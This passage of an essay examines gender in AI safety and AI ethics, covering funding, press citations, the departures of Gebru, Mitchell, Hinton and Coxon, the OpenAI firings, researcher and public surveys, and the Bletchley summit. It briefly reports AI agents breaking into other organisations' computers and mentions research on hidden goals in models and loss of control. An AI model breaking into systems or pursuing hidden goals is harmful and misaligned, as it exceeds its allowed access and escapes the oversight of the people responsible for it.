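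AI safety could still draw resources away indirectly. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries so they can compete for talented staff. A graduate who could study either biased hiring software or hidden goals in AI models may choose the field with more jobs and better pay. AI ethics would then lose people even if its funding did not fall. Researchers could check this by following graduates' careers and asking those who moved into AI safety what they would otherwise have done.

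Donors' priorities also affect which work gets funded. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, so a shortage of money does not explain why it funds so little work on present harms. In its call for people to start new AI safety organisations, it automatically screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk. A critic can fairly object to that choice without claiming that the money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. On the evidence so far, the growth of AI safety has been funded mostly by donors who were never major supporters of AI ethics.

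That growth does weaken one argument for putting extinction first, which is that the problem is neglected. Greaves and MacAskill cited one foundation's spending in 2020 as a sign of neglect, and that foundation now expects to spend more than thirty times as much. The problem may still deserve more money, given what is at stake, but a donor looking for neglected work now has a stronger reason than in 2020 to consider a group that helps women get fabricated pictures taken down.

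## Who is quoted, believed and listened to

Newspapers can cover discrimination and deepfakes at length and still quote mostly men. The best measurement comes from *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), published by Harvard University's Shorenstein Center, which studies the media and politics. Laura Manley and colleagues there analysed more than 78,000 American news articles about AI. Headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women (about 94 per cent of mentions), and reporters cited men as experts 4.3 times as often (about 81 per cent of citations).

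Men also predominate in news about other subjects, so some of the gap in AI news probably has causes unrelated to AI. The University of Bristol's *Gender Representation in Online News* reports that men appeared more often than women in both text and pictures across 2.35 million articles from more than 950 outlets. The proportions varied by topic and outlet.

Manley and colleagues also surveyed 5,403 American adults and tested whether they would claim to recognise invented AI executives. IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of men did. Yildirim's *Men Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) reports that women were less likely to do so and more likely to admit that they didn't know an answer. Yet men and women answered factual questions wrongly at about the same rate.

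People's descriptions of their own AI use showed a similar mismatch. Women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but desktop browsing records showed no statistically significant difference in whether they had. Among people who used it, men spent more of their browsing time on it than women did (4.6 per cent against 2.9 per cent). The records don't cover phone use, so the comparison is imperfect.

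This difference in confidence could explain some of the gap in quotations even if reporters had no prejudice. A reporter on deadline wants a definite answer, and men may be more willing to give one on subjects they know little about. But the survey covered the general public, and people who study AI for a living may behave differently.

### How much of the gap could reflect who runs AI companies

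Reporters who write about a company usually quote its leaders, and most leaders in AI are men. Bowman (2026), in *Are women missing out on tech jobs?*, puts men's share at 80 per cent of head-of-AI posts and 76 per cent of engineering posts, or 4 men for every woman among heads of AI and about 3.2 among engineers. Dividing the ratios of men to women in news coverage by these ratios shows how much of each gap men's larger share of the jobs does not account for.

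| | Men per woman in the news | Left over, compared with heads of AI | Left over, compared with engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited as experts | 4.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Named in headlines | 14.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

A figure of 1 would mean that men and women appeared in proportion to the posts they hold. The gap among experts therefore almost disappears if reporters mainly call heads of AI. Yildirim writes that the press quoted men out of proportion to the pool of AI talent. This is true if the pool is engineers, since women hold 24 per cent of engineering posts and got 19 per cent of the citations. Neither heads of AI nor engineers are the right comparison for a story about biased policing, where the relevant experts include sociologists, lawyers and campaigners. If many of them are women, reporters who call engineers are passing over more women than the table indicates.

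Leadership in general explains much less of the headline gap, but the fame of a few men might explain the rest. Headline writers like names that readers know, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman. If a handful of famous men received 73 per cent of men's headline mentions, the remaining mentions would split 4 to 1 between men and women, as the head-of-AI posts do. Researchers could check this by recounting without the ten most frequently named people.

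A gap in who is quoted might be unfair even if leadership positions explain it completely. If prejudice kept women from becoming heads of AI, reporters who quote only heads of AI pass its effects on to their readers. Miranda Fricker describes a *pre-emptive* form of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice stops people from asking someone for her view. A reporter commits this injustice if he never calls a well-qualified woman because he assumes she knows less. Counting citations cannot reveal this, so researchers would have to compare men and women with the same job and expertise.

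### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

People who warned about AI and then left or lost their jobs are another source of evidence, because their employers had to respond to them. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. With Emily Bender and others, they had written "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models, and submitted it to a conference. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes what followed.

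In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, but Kacholia had told him to read it aloud to Gebru and not to send it. Gebru said the document included a complaint that the paper was too bleak but no specific edits.

Gebru wrote a six-page reply, then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure her team could cope. She also emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories, and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once. According to Fortune (2020), Google said that it was accepting her resignation and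 that her email to the list was not the behaviour it expected of a manager. Gebru has always said that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, defended the decision. He said the paper fell below Google's standard for publication, partly because it left out newer work on making language models use less energy. According to TechForge (2021), he also said Gebru had shared it a day before the deadline, although internal review takes two weeks. But Simonite reports that the paper had already passed internal review and that Gebru had told Dean about it that autumn. Missing references were a poor reason for such a severe response, since academics normally fix them by revising the paper. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

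Gebru's departure attracted a lot of attention. The Next Web observed that the firing of an AI researcher does not normally draw a response from one of the world's most powerful chief executives, or coverage in the mainstream press. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to the company. Dean later apologised for how Google had handled the matter, but not for the decision.

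Mitchell publicly blamed racism and sexism at Google for Gebru's dismissal. She then used a program to search her work email for evidence of discrimination. Fortune (2021) reports that Google's security software detected her removing large amounts of data and locked her out. Google fired her on 19 February 2021 for breaking its code of conduct and its security rules, including by taking confidential documents. Her lawyers said she had lost her job after "raising concerns of race and gender equity at Google".

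Both accounts could be true, because a company can enforce a real rule against someone it already wants to get rid of. Determining whether that happened would require knowing how Google treated other employees who copied files in the same way.

### Hinton's farewell and Whittaker's answer

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in spring 2023. He was a vice-president there and had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He also warned about fake images, lost jobs and weapons that choose their own targets.

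Dean responded for Google again, this time by thanking Hinton for a decade of contributions. Dean had treated Gebru very differently, but the two scientists had put Google in different positions. Hinton said he had left so that he could speak freely, and added that Google had "acted very responsibly". Gebru had told hundreds of colleagues that the company was silencing people. Executives would probably have been less gracious to Hinton if he had said the same.

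The comparison became an open quarrel after Hinton said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Meredith Whittaker, who criticised him for it, had clashed with Google's management over AI ethics and a Pentagon contract before leaving in 2019. When Google ousted Gebru, Whittaker said its message to anyone doing critical research was "We're not going to tolerate it".

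Whittaker complained that Hinton had failed to support Gebru and Mitchell when they took risks and that he ranked their concerns too low. Neither complaint means he disbelieved them. A person can accept that a program discriminates against Black women and still think the end of humanity would be worse. Hinton's remark is therefore poor evidence of testimonial injustice. The remark may still have influenced how others saw the women's work, because a famous scientist had told a large television audience that it mattered less than his own.

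### Coxon and the researchers OpenAI dismissed

Jacob Coxon had much less standing than Hinton. Stanciuc (2026) describes him in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* as a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030.

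Coxon told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety, but feared that competition would force it to "cut corners" later. He was reporting his colleagues' beliefs and making a prediction, and had no misconduct at Anthropic to reveal. Gebru and Mitchell, by contrast, had spent years at Google as senior employees when they accused it of specific wrongs.

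Anthropic did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment, but at least two of its employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. In *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, Deutscher (2026) counted hundreds of responses from people who follow the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

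Solnit notes that some people doubted Coxon and suspected a publicity stunt, which she puts down to a deep distrust of everyone in the industry. They were discounting a man's word because of where he had worked. Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had given up money to speak, although he still owned a stake in OpenAI.

A month later, on 9 October, OpenAI said that it had fired three AI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three rejected OpenAI's account and accused it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press covered the dispute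 in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Google had similarly said that it fired Mitchell for mishandling confidential information. An AI company can dismiss critics from either camp on such grounds, and outsiders can seldom check the accusation because the evidence is also confidential.

### Is the pattern testimonial injustice?

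These cases are testimonial injustice only if prejudice made people believe the women less than they deserved. The table lists some other differences between the cases.

| Who | Main warning | Position | Criticised the employer? | How the job ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | Harm from large language models | Joint head of a research team | Yes | Google ended it, calling it a resignation |
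| Mitchell, 2021 | Racism and sexism at Google | Joint head of the same team | Yes | Google fired her |
| Hinton, 2023 | Machines smarter than people | Vice-president and Turing Award winner | No | He resigned |
| Coxon, 2026 | Extinction within the decade | Researcher, four months at Anthropic | Yes | He resigned |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | OpenAI putting its interests before safety | Safety researchers | Yes | OpenAI fired them |

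Hinton and Coxon announced their own departures, so their employers could not fire them for what they said next. Gebru and Mitchell wanted to change Google from inside. Comparing the men's exits with the women's therefore also means comparing people who had left with people who had stayed to argue.

Fame and seniority could explain the respect Hinton received, but not why Coxon reached more than 100 million people overnight. Timing and the public mood explain that better. Gebru warned about language models two years before ChatGPT's release, when few people outside the field had used one. Coxon posted weeks after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. On the same day, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, about the equations for fluid motion. A woman with Coxon's job might have reached just as many people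 that week.

The subject of a warning also affects how it is received, since extinction threatens every reader and a biased program may threaten only some. Inside a company, the subject can also matter because of what the company sells. One Google employee told Simonite that resistance to critical research grew as the research came closer to search and advertising. After Gebru left, company lawyers changed another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and removing references to Google's technology. Nicholas Carlini, a male researcher, complained in a long internal email and compared the changes to Big Brother intervening. His case suggests that Google would have interfered with "Stochastic Parrots" whoever had written it, though he kept his job.

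Gebru was working at Microsoft in 2018 when she and Joy Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, which criticised software from Microsoft and other companies. Microsoft issued a contrite statement, and its research laboratory promoted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. Gebru's message at Google was much the same, so prejudice against her cannot be the whole reason for what happened there. Microsoft kept its researchers relatively separate from its business, and *Gender Shades* gave error rates that its engineers could check.

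Documents can have a similar effect. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, accused the company of harming teenagers and supported the charge with thousands of pages of its internal research. Within days she testified to an attentive Senate committee. The following year, Google fired Blake Lemoine, who had said publicly that one of its chatbots was sentient. He too received enormous coverage, but most experts dismissed his claim. In these two cases the evidence seems to have mattered more than the speaker's gender.

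Some of what happened to Gebru and Mitchell before they lost their jobs looks like testimonial injustice. In summer 2020, a male colleague praised a new text generator on an internal mailing list. Gebru replied with a warning from a prominent woman in the field that such systems could produce racist and sexist language, and the colleagues who wrote next ignored her reply. In September, 40 employees met to discuss the future of language models. Nobody invited the Ethical AI team, although two other responsible AI teams attended. An internal document that Gebru and Mitchell circulated with two others in 2019 said that senior managers dismissed women's observations about inequality as "temper tantrums".

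The last example fits Fricker's definition well, because a manager who treats a complaint as a tantrum is not considering whether it is true. But these examples come mostly from the women's own accounts of a bitter conflict. Another Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided certain subjects for fear of an argument. That description could be fair, or it could reflect the prejudice Fricker describes, if the same colleagues would have called an equally combative man forthright.

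Mitchell suggested how to tell the difference when she asked how likely she was to miss a meeting she should attend, and how likely a male colleague was to miss one. Google could check this in its calendars. If women on its research teams were invited to fewer meetings than men who did the same work, one employee's personality would not explain the gap.

Gebru's dismissal fits the concept less well. She and others think Google wanted to suppress criticism of a profitable technology. If they are right, executives may have believed the paper. Punishing someone for saying something true but inconvenient is a serious wrong, but it differs from failing to believe her and needs different remedies. Training managers to notice prejudice would do little to prevent censorship. Legal protection for whistleblowers would do more, and it would help Korbak and his colleagues as much as Gebru.

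### The same warning under different names

An experiment could separate these explanations. Participants would read a short news story about an AI researcher who resigns and issues a warning. The story would have eight versions, identical except for three details that the experimenters would assign at random: whether the researcher has a man's or a woman's name, whether the warning is about extinction or discrimination, and whether the researcher is a famous professor or a junior employee. Because everyone would read the story in the same month, timing and the public mood could not explain any differences.

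Participants would then answer two questions: how likely the warning is to be true, and how bad the danger would be if it were. The first measures belief, and the second measures the kind of ranking Hinton made. If people believed a woman less than a man who gave the identical warning, that would be good evidence of testimonial injustice. If they believed both equally but thought discrimination mattered less than extinction, the disadvantage would come from the subject of the warning rather than the speaker's gender. Women would still be affected more if they wrote about discrimination more often than men did, but men who wrote about it would face the same disadvantage.

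About 800 participants would give the experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between male and female names. The experimenters would need about four times as many people to test whether that difference was larger, by the same amount, for extinction than for discrimination, and more still to vary race as well. Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersectionality would predict that an experiment using only white-sounding names could miss the prejudice that Gebru, a Black woman, describes.

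Experimenters could also test reporters, not just ordinary readers. They could write to reporters posing as equally qualified male and female experts, offer to comment on a story about AI, and count the replies each group received. Researchers have used this method for decades to detect discrimination by employers. With reporters, it would directly measure Fricker's pre-emptive form of injustice, but it would mean deceiving busy people.

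No published experiment appears to have tested whether people respond differently to warnings about AI when they come from women rather than men. The large Zurich experiments varied the risks people read about but not who gave the warning. The closest evidence comes from other fields. In *The Matilda Effect in Science Communication* (2013), Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick and colleagues asked 243 young communication researchers to rate summaries of conference papers and varied the authors' names. The raters judged the scientific quality to be higher when the authors appeared to be men, especially on subjects associated with men.

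If that result carried over to AI, women who warn about extinction, such as Ajeya Cotra and Katja Grace, would lose more credibility because of their gender than women in AI ethics would. This assumes that audiences treat extinction as a hard, masculine subject and social harm as a soft one, as feminist scholars argue.

Other experiments with names have given conflicting results. In 2012, Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues found that science professors rated an applicant for a laboratory job as more competent, and offered a higher salary, when the application carried the name John rather than Jennifer. In 2015, Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci asked 873 academics to choose between equally qualified candidates for junior professorships in science and engineering, and they preferred women by two to one. The academics in the 2015 study knew that the candidates were outstanding, while the professors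 in the 2012 study were judging a student with a mixed record. Prejudice may have more influence when the evidence about a person is ambiguous, and readers have very ambiguous evidence when they judge a forecast about AI from somebody they have never heard of.

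## Whether gender predicts which risks people put first

Even if men in AI safety and AI ethics worry more about extinction and women more about discrimination, as the dispute between the fields can suggest, the same may not be true of men and women in general. Who enters these fields depends on what people studied, whom they know and how colleagues treat them, as well as on what they believe.

### Men and women in AI safety

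In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 125 technical alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who do other work. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers and by about two to one among the effective altruists.

AE Studio recruited volunteers through posts on two web forums, promising to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. One critic, who had given up on the survey partway through, guessed that it had mostly attracted junior people who put a low value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent of the alignment researchers had funding for their work, and that some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The sample therefore included established researchers, though it may not have represented them. The male majority seems to have been smaller, nearer five to one, among people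 with less than six months' experience. If the critic was right that the survey mostly attracted junior people, the rest of the field may be even more male than the survey suggests.

The sample also contained only about a dozen women working on alignment. Even if AE Studio had picked its 125 researchers at random, the true share of women among alignment researchers could plausibly be between 6 and 17 per cent. AE Studio reported that these women were slightly less inclined than the men to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and keener to involve other disciplines, but a dozen people are too few to conclude much about how women in the field think.

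AI safety also includes people who work on laws and institutions. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, compared the interests of 719 men and women who applied in 2024 and early 2025. Men's interest most exceeded women's in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, while women's most exceeded men's in governance. MATS suggested that this reflected what applicants had studied, since men make up about 80 per cent of people in software engineering and physics, and women about 60 per cent in the humanities. A survey of technical researchers misses most people who work on governance, so the ratio of nine men to one woman probably overstates how male AI safety is as a whole.

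### Men and women in AI ethics

Men outnumber women in AI ethics too. *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) compared 381 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 14,179 papers from ten leading computer science conferences, all from 2018 to 2020. It used a program to infer authors' gender from their names, a method that can misclassify individuals. Men made up an estimated 67.6 per cent of authors at the ethics conferences and 78.8 per cent at the others.

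The ethics conferences did no better on race. Acuna and Liang estimated that 52 per cent of authors at these conferences were white, compared with 37 per cent at the computer science conferences, where many more authors were Asian. About 3 per cent of authors were Black at both. White women could therefore account for much of the improvement in gender balance. Kimberlé Crenshaw's work on intersectionality gives researchers reason to look for this kind of pattern.

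More recent figures come from research on language technology. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, took 15 research topics and looked up the 50 authors whom a search engine ranked as most relevant to each. Tint identified their gender mainly from the pronouns in public profiles. Women made up 34 per cent of the leading researchers on fairness, bias and ethics, but only 18 per cent on topics such as machine translation and speech recognition. For comparison, women hold 13.8 per cent of the editorial posts at 71 leading AI journals, according to *Still a Man's World?*

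The table puts these figures together with those from the 2024 EA Survey, a regular survey of effective altruists that 2,078 people answered.

| Group | Women (%) | Men for each woman |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | about 10 | about 9 |
| Editors of AI journals | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| Leading language-technology researchers, other topics | 18 | 4.6 |
| Authors at computer science conferences | 21.2 | 3.7 |
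| Effective altruists | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Authors at AI ethics conferences | 32.4 | 2.1 |
| Leading language-technology researchers on fairness, bias and ethics | 34 | 1.9 |

Alignment has more than four times as many men per woman as the AI ethics conferences. Computer science, from which both fields recruit, lies between them. Alignment has about 2.4 times as many men per woman as the computer science conferences, which have about 1.8 times as many as the ethics conferences. The difference therefore arises both because alignment attracts or keeps unusually few women and because AI ethics attracts or keeps unusually many. These ratios are rough because the figures for each group come from different years and methods.

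Effective altruism is only a little more male than AI ethics. Critics who call it a movement of men are right that most of its members are men, but men are also the majority at the critics' own conferences.

### Two networks of researchers

The difference in gender balance between AI safety and AI ethics might matter less if researchers in the two fields often worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They labelled each author "safety", "ethics" or "mixed" by the keywords in their papers, and counted who had written papers together. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations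 were within one group, compared with about 50 per cent if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to group.

The separation is real, but the 83.1 per cent figure overstates it. The figure fits Roytburg and Miller's separate results for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) only if it leaves out every collaboration that involved a mixed author. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 were mixed, meaning they had written something that touched on both subjects. The figure therefore describes only about half of these authors.

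Roytburg and Miller also stress how much the two camps depend on a few people to connect them, but most of this dependence is a normal feature of academic networks. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent.

They did not record anyone's gender, so their study can't show whether women collaborate across the divide more or less than men do. It does suggest one way an imbalance could last. People often hear about jobs from those they already work with, and someone in alignment who recommends former co-authors will mostly recommend men.

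Safety research is also growing faster than ethics research. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety research rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

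This growth affects women's overall share of researchers even if nobody leaves AI ethics. Suppose women are 10 per cent of safety researchers and 32 per cent of ethics researchers. If the fields are the same size, women make up 21 per cent of researchers across both. If safety becomes twice as large as ethics, their share falls to about 17 per cent.

### Why women might leave or never join

Tint proposes several reasons why women in language technology concentrate in fairness research. Some may choose it because bias affects them. Others may find colleagues there more welcoming, or follow the example of women already in the field, while professors elsewhere may prefer students who resemble themselves. These causes reinforce each other, since each woman who joins makes others more likely to follow. Tint did not test any of them, but they could also explain why few women enter alignment, where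 men outnumber women nine to one.

Another proposed reason is sexual harassment. *Time* magazine reported in February 2023 that seven women connected to effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. They thought the movement was partly to blame, because most of its members were men and its professional, social and romantic circles overlapped. In such a setting, a woman who rejects or reports a man may have to worry about her next job or grant.

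The report raised doubts about how well the Centre for Effective Altruism's existing complaints team worked. Within weeks a prominent member of the movement said one of the accounts was about him, apologised, and resigned from the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that the centre was then part of. Effective Ventures hired a law firm to investigate his conduct and how the team had handled it. Other members objected that some of the accused men had little to do with effective altruism.

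Seven accounts are enough to show a serious problem, but not how common it is or whether it explains the shortage of women. Harassment is also widespread in universities, where many AI ethics researchers work. A 2018 report by the US National Academies found that more than half of women working in universities had experienced some form of it, including sexist hostility. To attribute the difference between the fields to harassment, a researcher would have to show that it is worse in AI safety or that women there have less protection from it.

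In the EA Survey, women made up 26.5 per cent of respondents in 2020, 29.3 per cent in 2022 and 26.3 per cent in 2024. One would expect a fall after 2022 if the report, or the behaviour it described, had driven women away, but this fall only returned their share to about its 2020 level, and different people answer the survey each time. Women make up a larger share of people who joined recently than of those who joined long ago. This could mean that the movement has become better at recruiting women, or that women leave sooner than men. Interviews with people who have left would help settle which.

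### What men and women worry about

Surveys of the public show a different gender pattern from the fields' membership. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts that autumn. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers separately for men and women.

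| Share who say (%) | Men, public | Women, public | Men, experts | Women, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46 | 55 | 11 | 24 |
| They are more excited than concerned | 15 | 7 | 53 | 30 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 22 | 12 | 63 | 36 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 31 | 18 | 81 | 64 |
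| AI's designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well | 33 | 22 | 50 | 27 |

Among both experts and the general public, women were more worried than men, but expertise made a bigger difference than gender. Female experts were much less likely than men in the general public to be mainly concerned.

Later polls have also found women more worried. The UMBC Institute of Politics' *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that in November 2025, 67 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men in Maryland were "very" concerned about AI replacing jobs. The national survey had found men and women about equally worried about job loss, so the size of the difference seems to depend on the place, the date and the wording. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) found that women were still more pessimistic about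 AI in general in February 2026. By then 44 per cent of each sex used ChatGPT (Pew Research Center, 2026), so women's greater pessimism probably does not come from never having tried a chatbot.

Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and colleagues used a survey of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians in late 2023 to look for the causes of the gender gap in views of AI's risks. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38 on a ten-point scale of whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. ScienceBlog reports that the researchers traced the difference to how people feel about taking risks in general and to the jobs they hold.

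McClain and colleagues found that 55 per cent of both the public and the experts were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI. Among the experts, women were far more worried about this than men. In the general public, most gender differences on specific concerns were minimal, and McClain and colleagues did not single out bias as an exception. The stereotype that women worry about discrimination while men worry about something else therefore fits women as a whole poorly.

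The experts' answers may partly reflect what they study. Pew found its experts by listing people who had spoken or published at 21 conferences, three of them devoted to ethics, fairness or access. If the women in its sample came disproportionately from those three, they would worry more about bias because they had chosen to research it. McClain and colleagues did not compare men and women within the same specialism. Only 12 per cent of those listed responded, and about 210 of the respondents, or 21 per cent, were women.

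There is much less evidence on whether men and women differ in their fear of extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 per cent of 3,008 American voters polled in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause humanity's extinction, but that figure combines men and women. Women worry more about AI in general, so it is plausible that they fear extinction at least as much as men do. This isn't proof, because someone can worry a great deal about AI's effects on jobs and schools and still think extinction is absurd.

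Jain's poll also shows that people can fear a danger without putting it first. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. So even if a poll found women more afraid of extinction than men, it would not show that women wanted governments to deal with it before deepfakes or the cost of living.

### The white male effect

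Women's greater worry about AI fits an older finding about technology. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans, who rated 25 hazards, including nuclear waste and pesticides. White men consistently gave lower ratings than white women or men and women of other races did. Researchers later named this the *white male effect*.

Most white men rated the risks much as everyone else did, but about 30 per cent of them rated the risks extremely low, which pulled down the average. Compared with the rest of the sample, these men were more likely to have a degree (43 per cent against 26), to live in a household with an income above $50,000 (32 against 21) and to be conservative (48 against 33). They also trusted experts and authorities more. Flynn and colleagues suggested that such men see less danger because they create, manage and benefit from much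 of the technology in question.

Later studies supported the idea that the effect depends on social position and outlook rather than biology. In 2007 Dan Kahan and colleagues, using a survey of 1,800 Americans, traced the effect largely to white men who favoured social hierarchy and individualism. They argued that people dismiss a risk when taking it seriously would threaten activities that give them status. In 2011 Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid found no such difference between men and women in Sweden, a more equal society, though people from foreign backgrounds saw more risk than native Swedes did.

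Concern about AI fits the white male effect only in part, because women are more worried than men but white Americans are more worried than other Americans. McClain and colleagues found that 54 per cent of white adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 47 per cent of Black and Hispanic adults and 28 per cent of English-speaking Asian adults. Age may explain some of the racial difference, because older Americans worry more about AI and are more often white. Applying the white male effect to AI would require comparing white men directly with each of the other groups, at the same age and level of education.

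The effect also does not easily explain the men in AI safety, who say the technology could kill everyone. It predicts that well-educated, well-paid white men will play down the dangers of a technology they help to build. Some of AI's enthusiasts fit that prediction, and 81 per cent of Pew's male experts expected AI to benefit them. Politics may partly explain why the men in AI safety differ, since 70 per cent of effective altruists in the 2024 survey placed themselves on the left, while the men who saw little risk in 1994 were disproportionately conservative.

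The white male effect therefore gives some support to the feminist criticism that men in powerful positions underrate hazards that mostly hurt other people. It counts against another, Timnit Gebru's suggestion that privilege makes men exaggerate the danger of extinction, because privileged people usually see less danger.

### How much of the split comes from belief

About a tenth of alignment researchers are women. If women in the public fear extinction from AI at least as much as men do, something other than a lack of concern must be keeping that share low. The shortage of women in computer science is one obvious cause, and the experiences of women who do join AI safety may be another.

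This argument has a gap, because very few people work in alignment and they are not typical. Two groups can worry equally on average while one contains more people convinced enough of a danger to change careers. A poll of the whole public provides little information about such a small minority. Researchers could learn more by asking computer science students how likely they think extinction is, then tracking which of them go into AI safety. If women and men who gave the same answer entered the field at different rates, belief could not explain the difference.

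A survey of effective altruists offers some evidence about people who already know the arguments. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that women and non-binary people rated climate change, mental health and global poverty somewhat more highly than men did. Men wanted to give only marginally more of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, a category that included global catastrophes. Rethink Priorities found that such demographic effects were small compared with the effect of involvement in the movement. Highly involved respondents would give 39 per cent of resources to longtermist causes, and less involved respondents 30 per cent.

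Women who thought the movement paid too much attention to AI may have left before the survey, which would make the views of those who stayed closer to the men's. Still, the result fits the example of Katja Grace and the other women who argue for putting extinction risk first. Among people who have joined the same community, gender is a weak predictor of how they rank its causes.

If recruitment explains much of the imbalance, AI safety could become less male without anyone changing their mind about the risk of extinction. The MATS applications suggest that hiring more people for governance work would help. It would help less if the new staff had little influence over technical research, because women would then join the field without gaining much say in which dangers its researchers study.

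## Whose harms governments act on

Governments also choose which of AI's dangers to study, and they can force companies to act. Critics who say fear of extinction has crowded out concern about present harms often point to the AI summit Britain held in November 2023. The summit's programme supports their claim, but many of the laws governments have passed since then do not.

### The Bletchley summit

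In the UK, Rishi Sunak's government invited about 100 people to a two-day summit at Bletchley Park. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two kinds of risk to discuss. *Misuse* meant people using AI to do things like build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and *loss of control* meant advanced systems acting against human intentions. Officials wrote that they did not want to play down bias, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could best deal with them.

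*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the summit's choice of subject as precise, since forums such as the G7 and the OECD mostly concentrated on other matters. But leaving a harm to another forum protects people only if that forum acts on it. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025), a review of international AI rules, found that the OECD's AI principles mention gender once and the G7's code of conduct never does. Both are voluntary, but the Council of Europe, another body the British officials named, later agreed a binding treaty.

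In a letter to Sunak two days before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations called the event "a missed opportunity" and said it marginalised the people and workers most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). They also objected to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules, as quoted by UNI Global Union. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, which helped to organise the letter, said that AI was already influencing who gets hired and fired, while working people had no place in the discussions.

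The UK government's list of confirmed attendees supports her. It has 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 companies and industry bodies, but no trade union and no group devoted to women's rights. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, Stephanie Hare went further and called civil society "noticeably absent". That was an exaggeration, because the list includes the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. It also includes several organisations concerned with extinction, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute.

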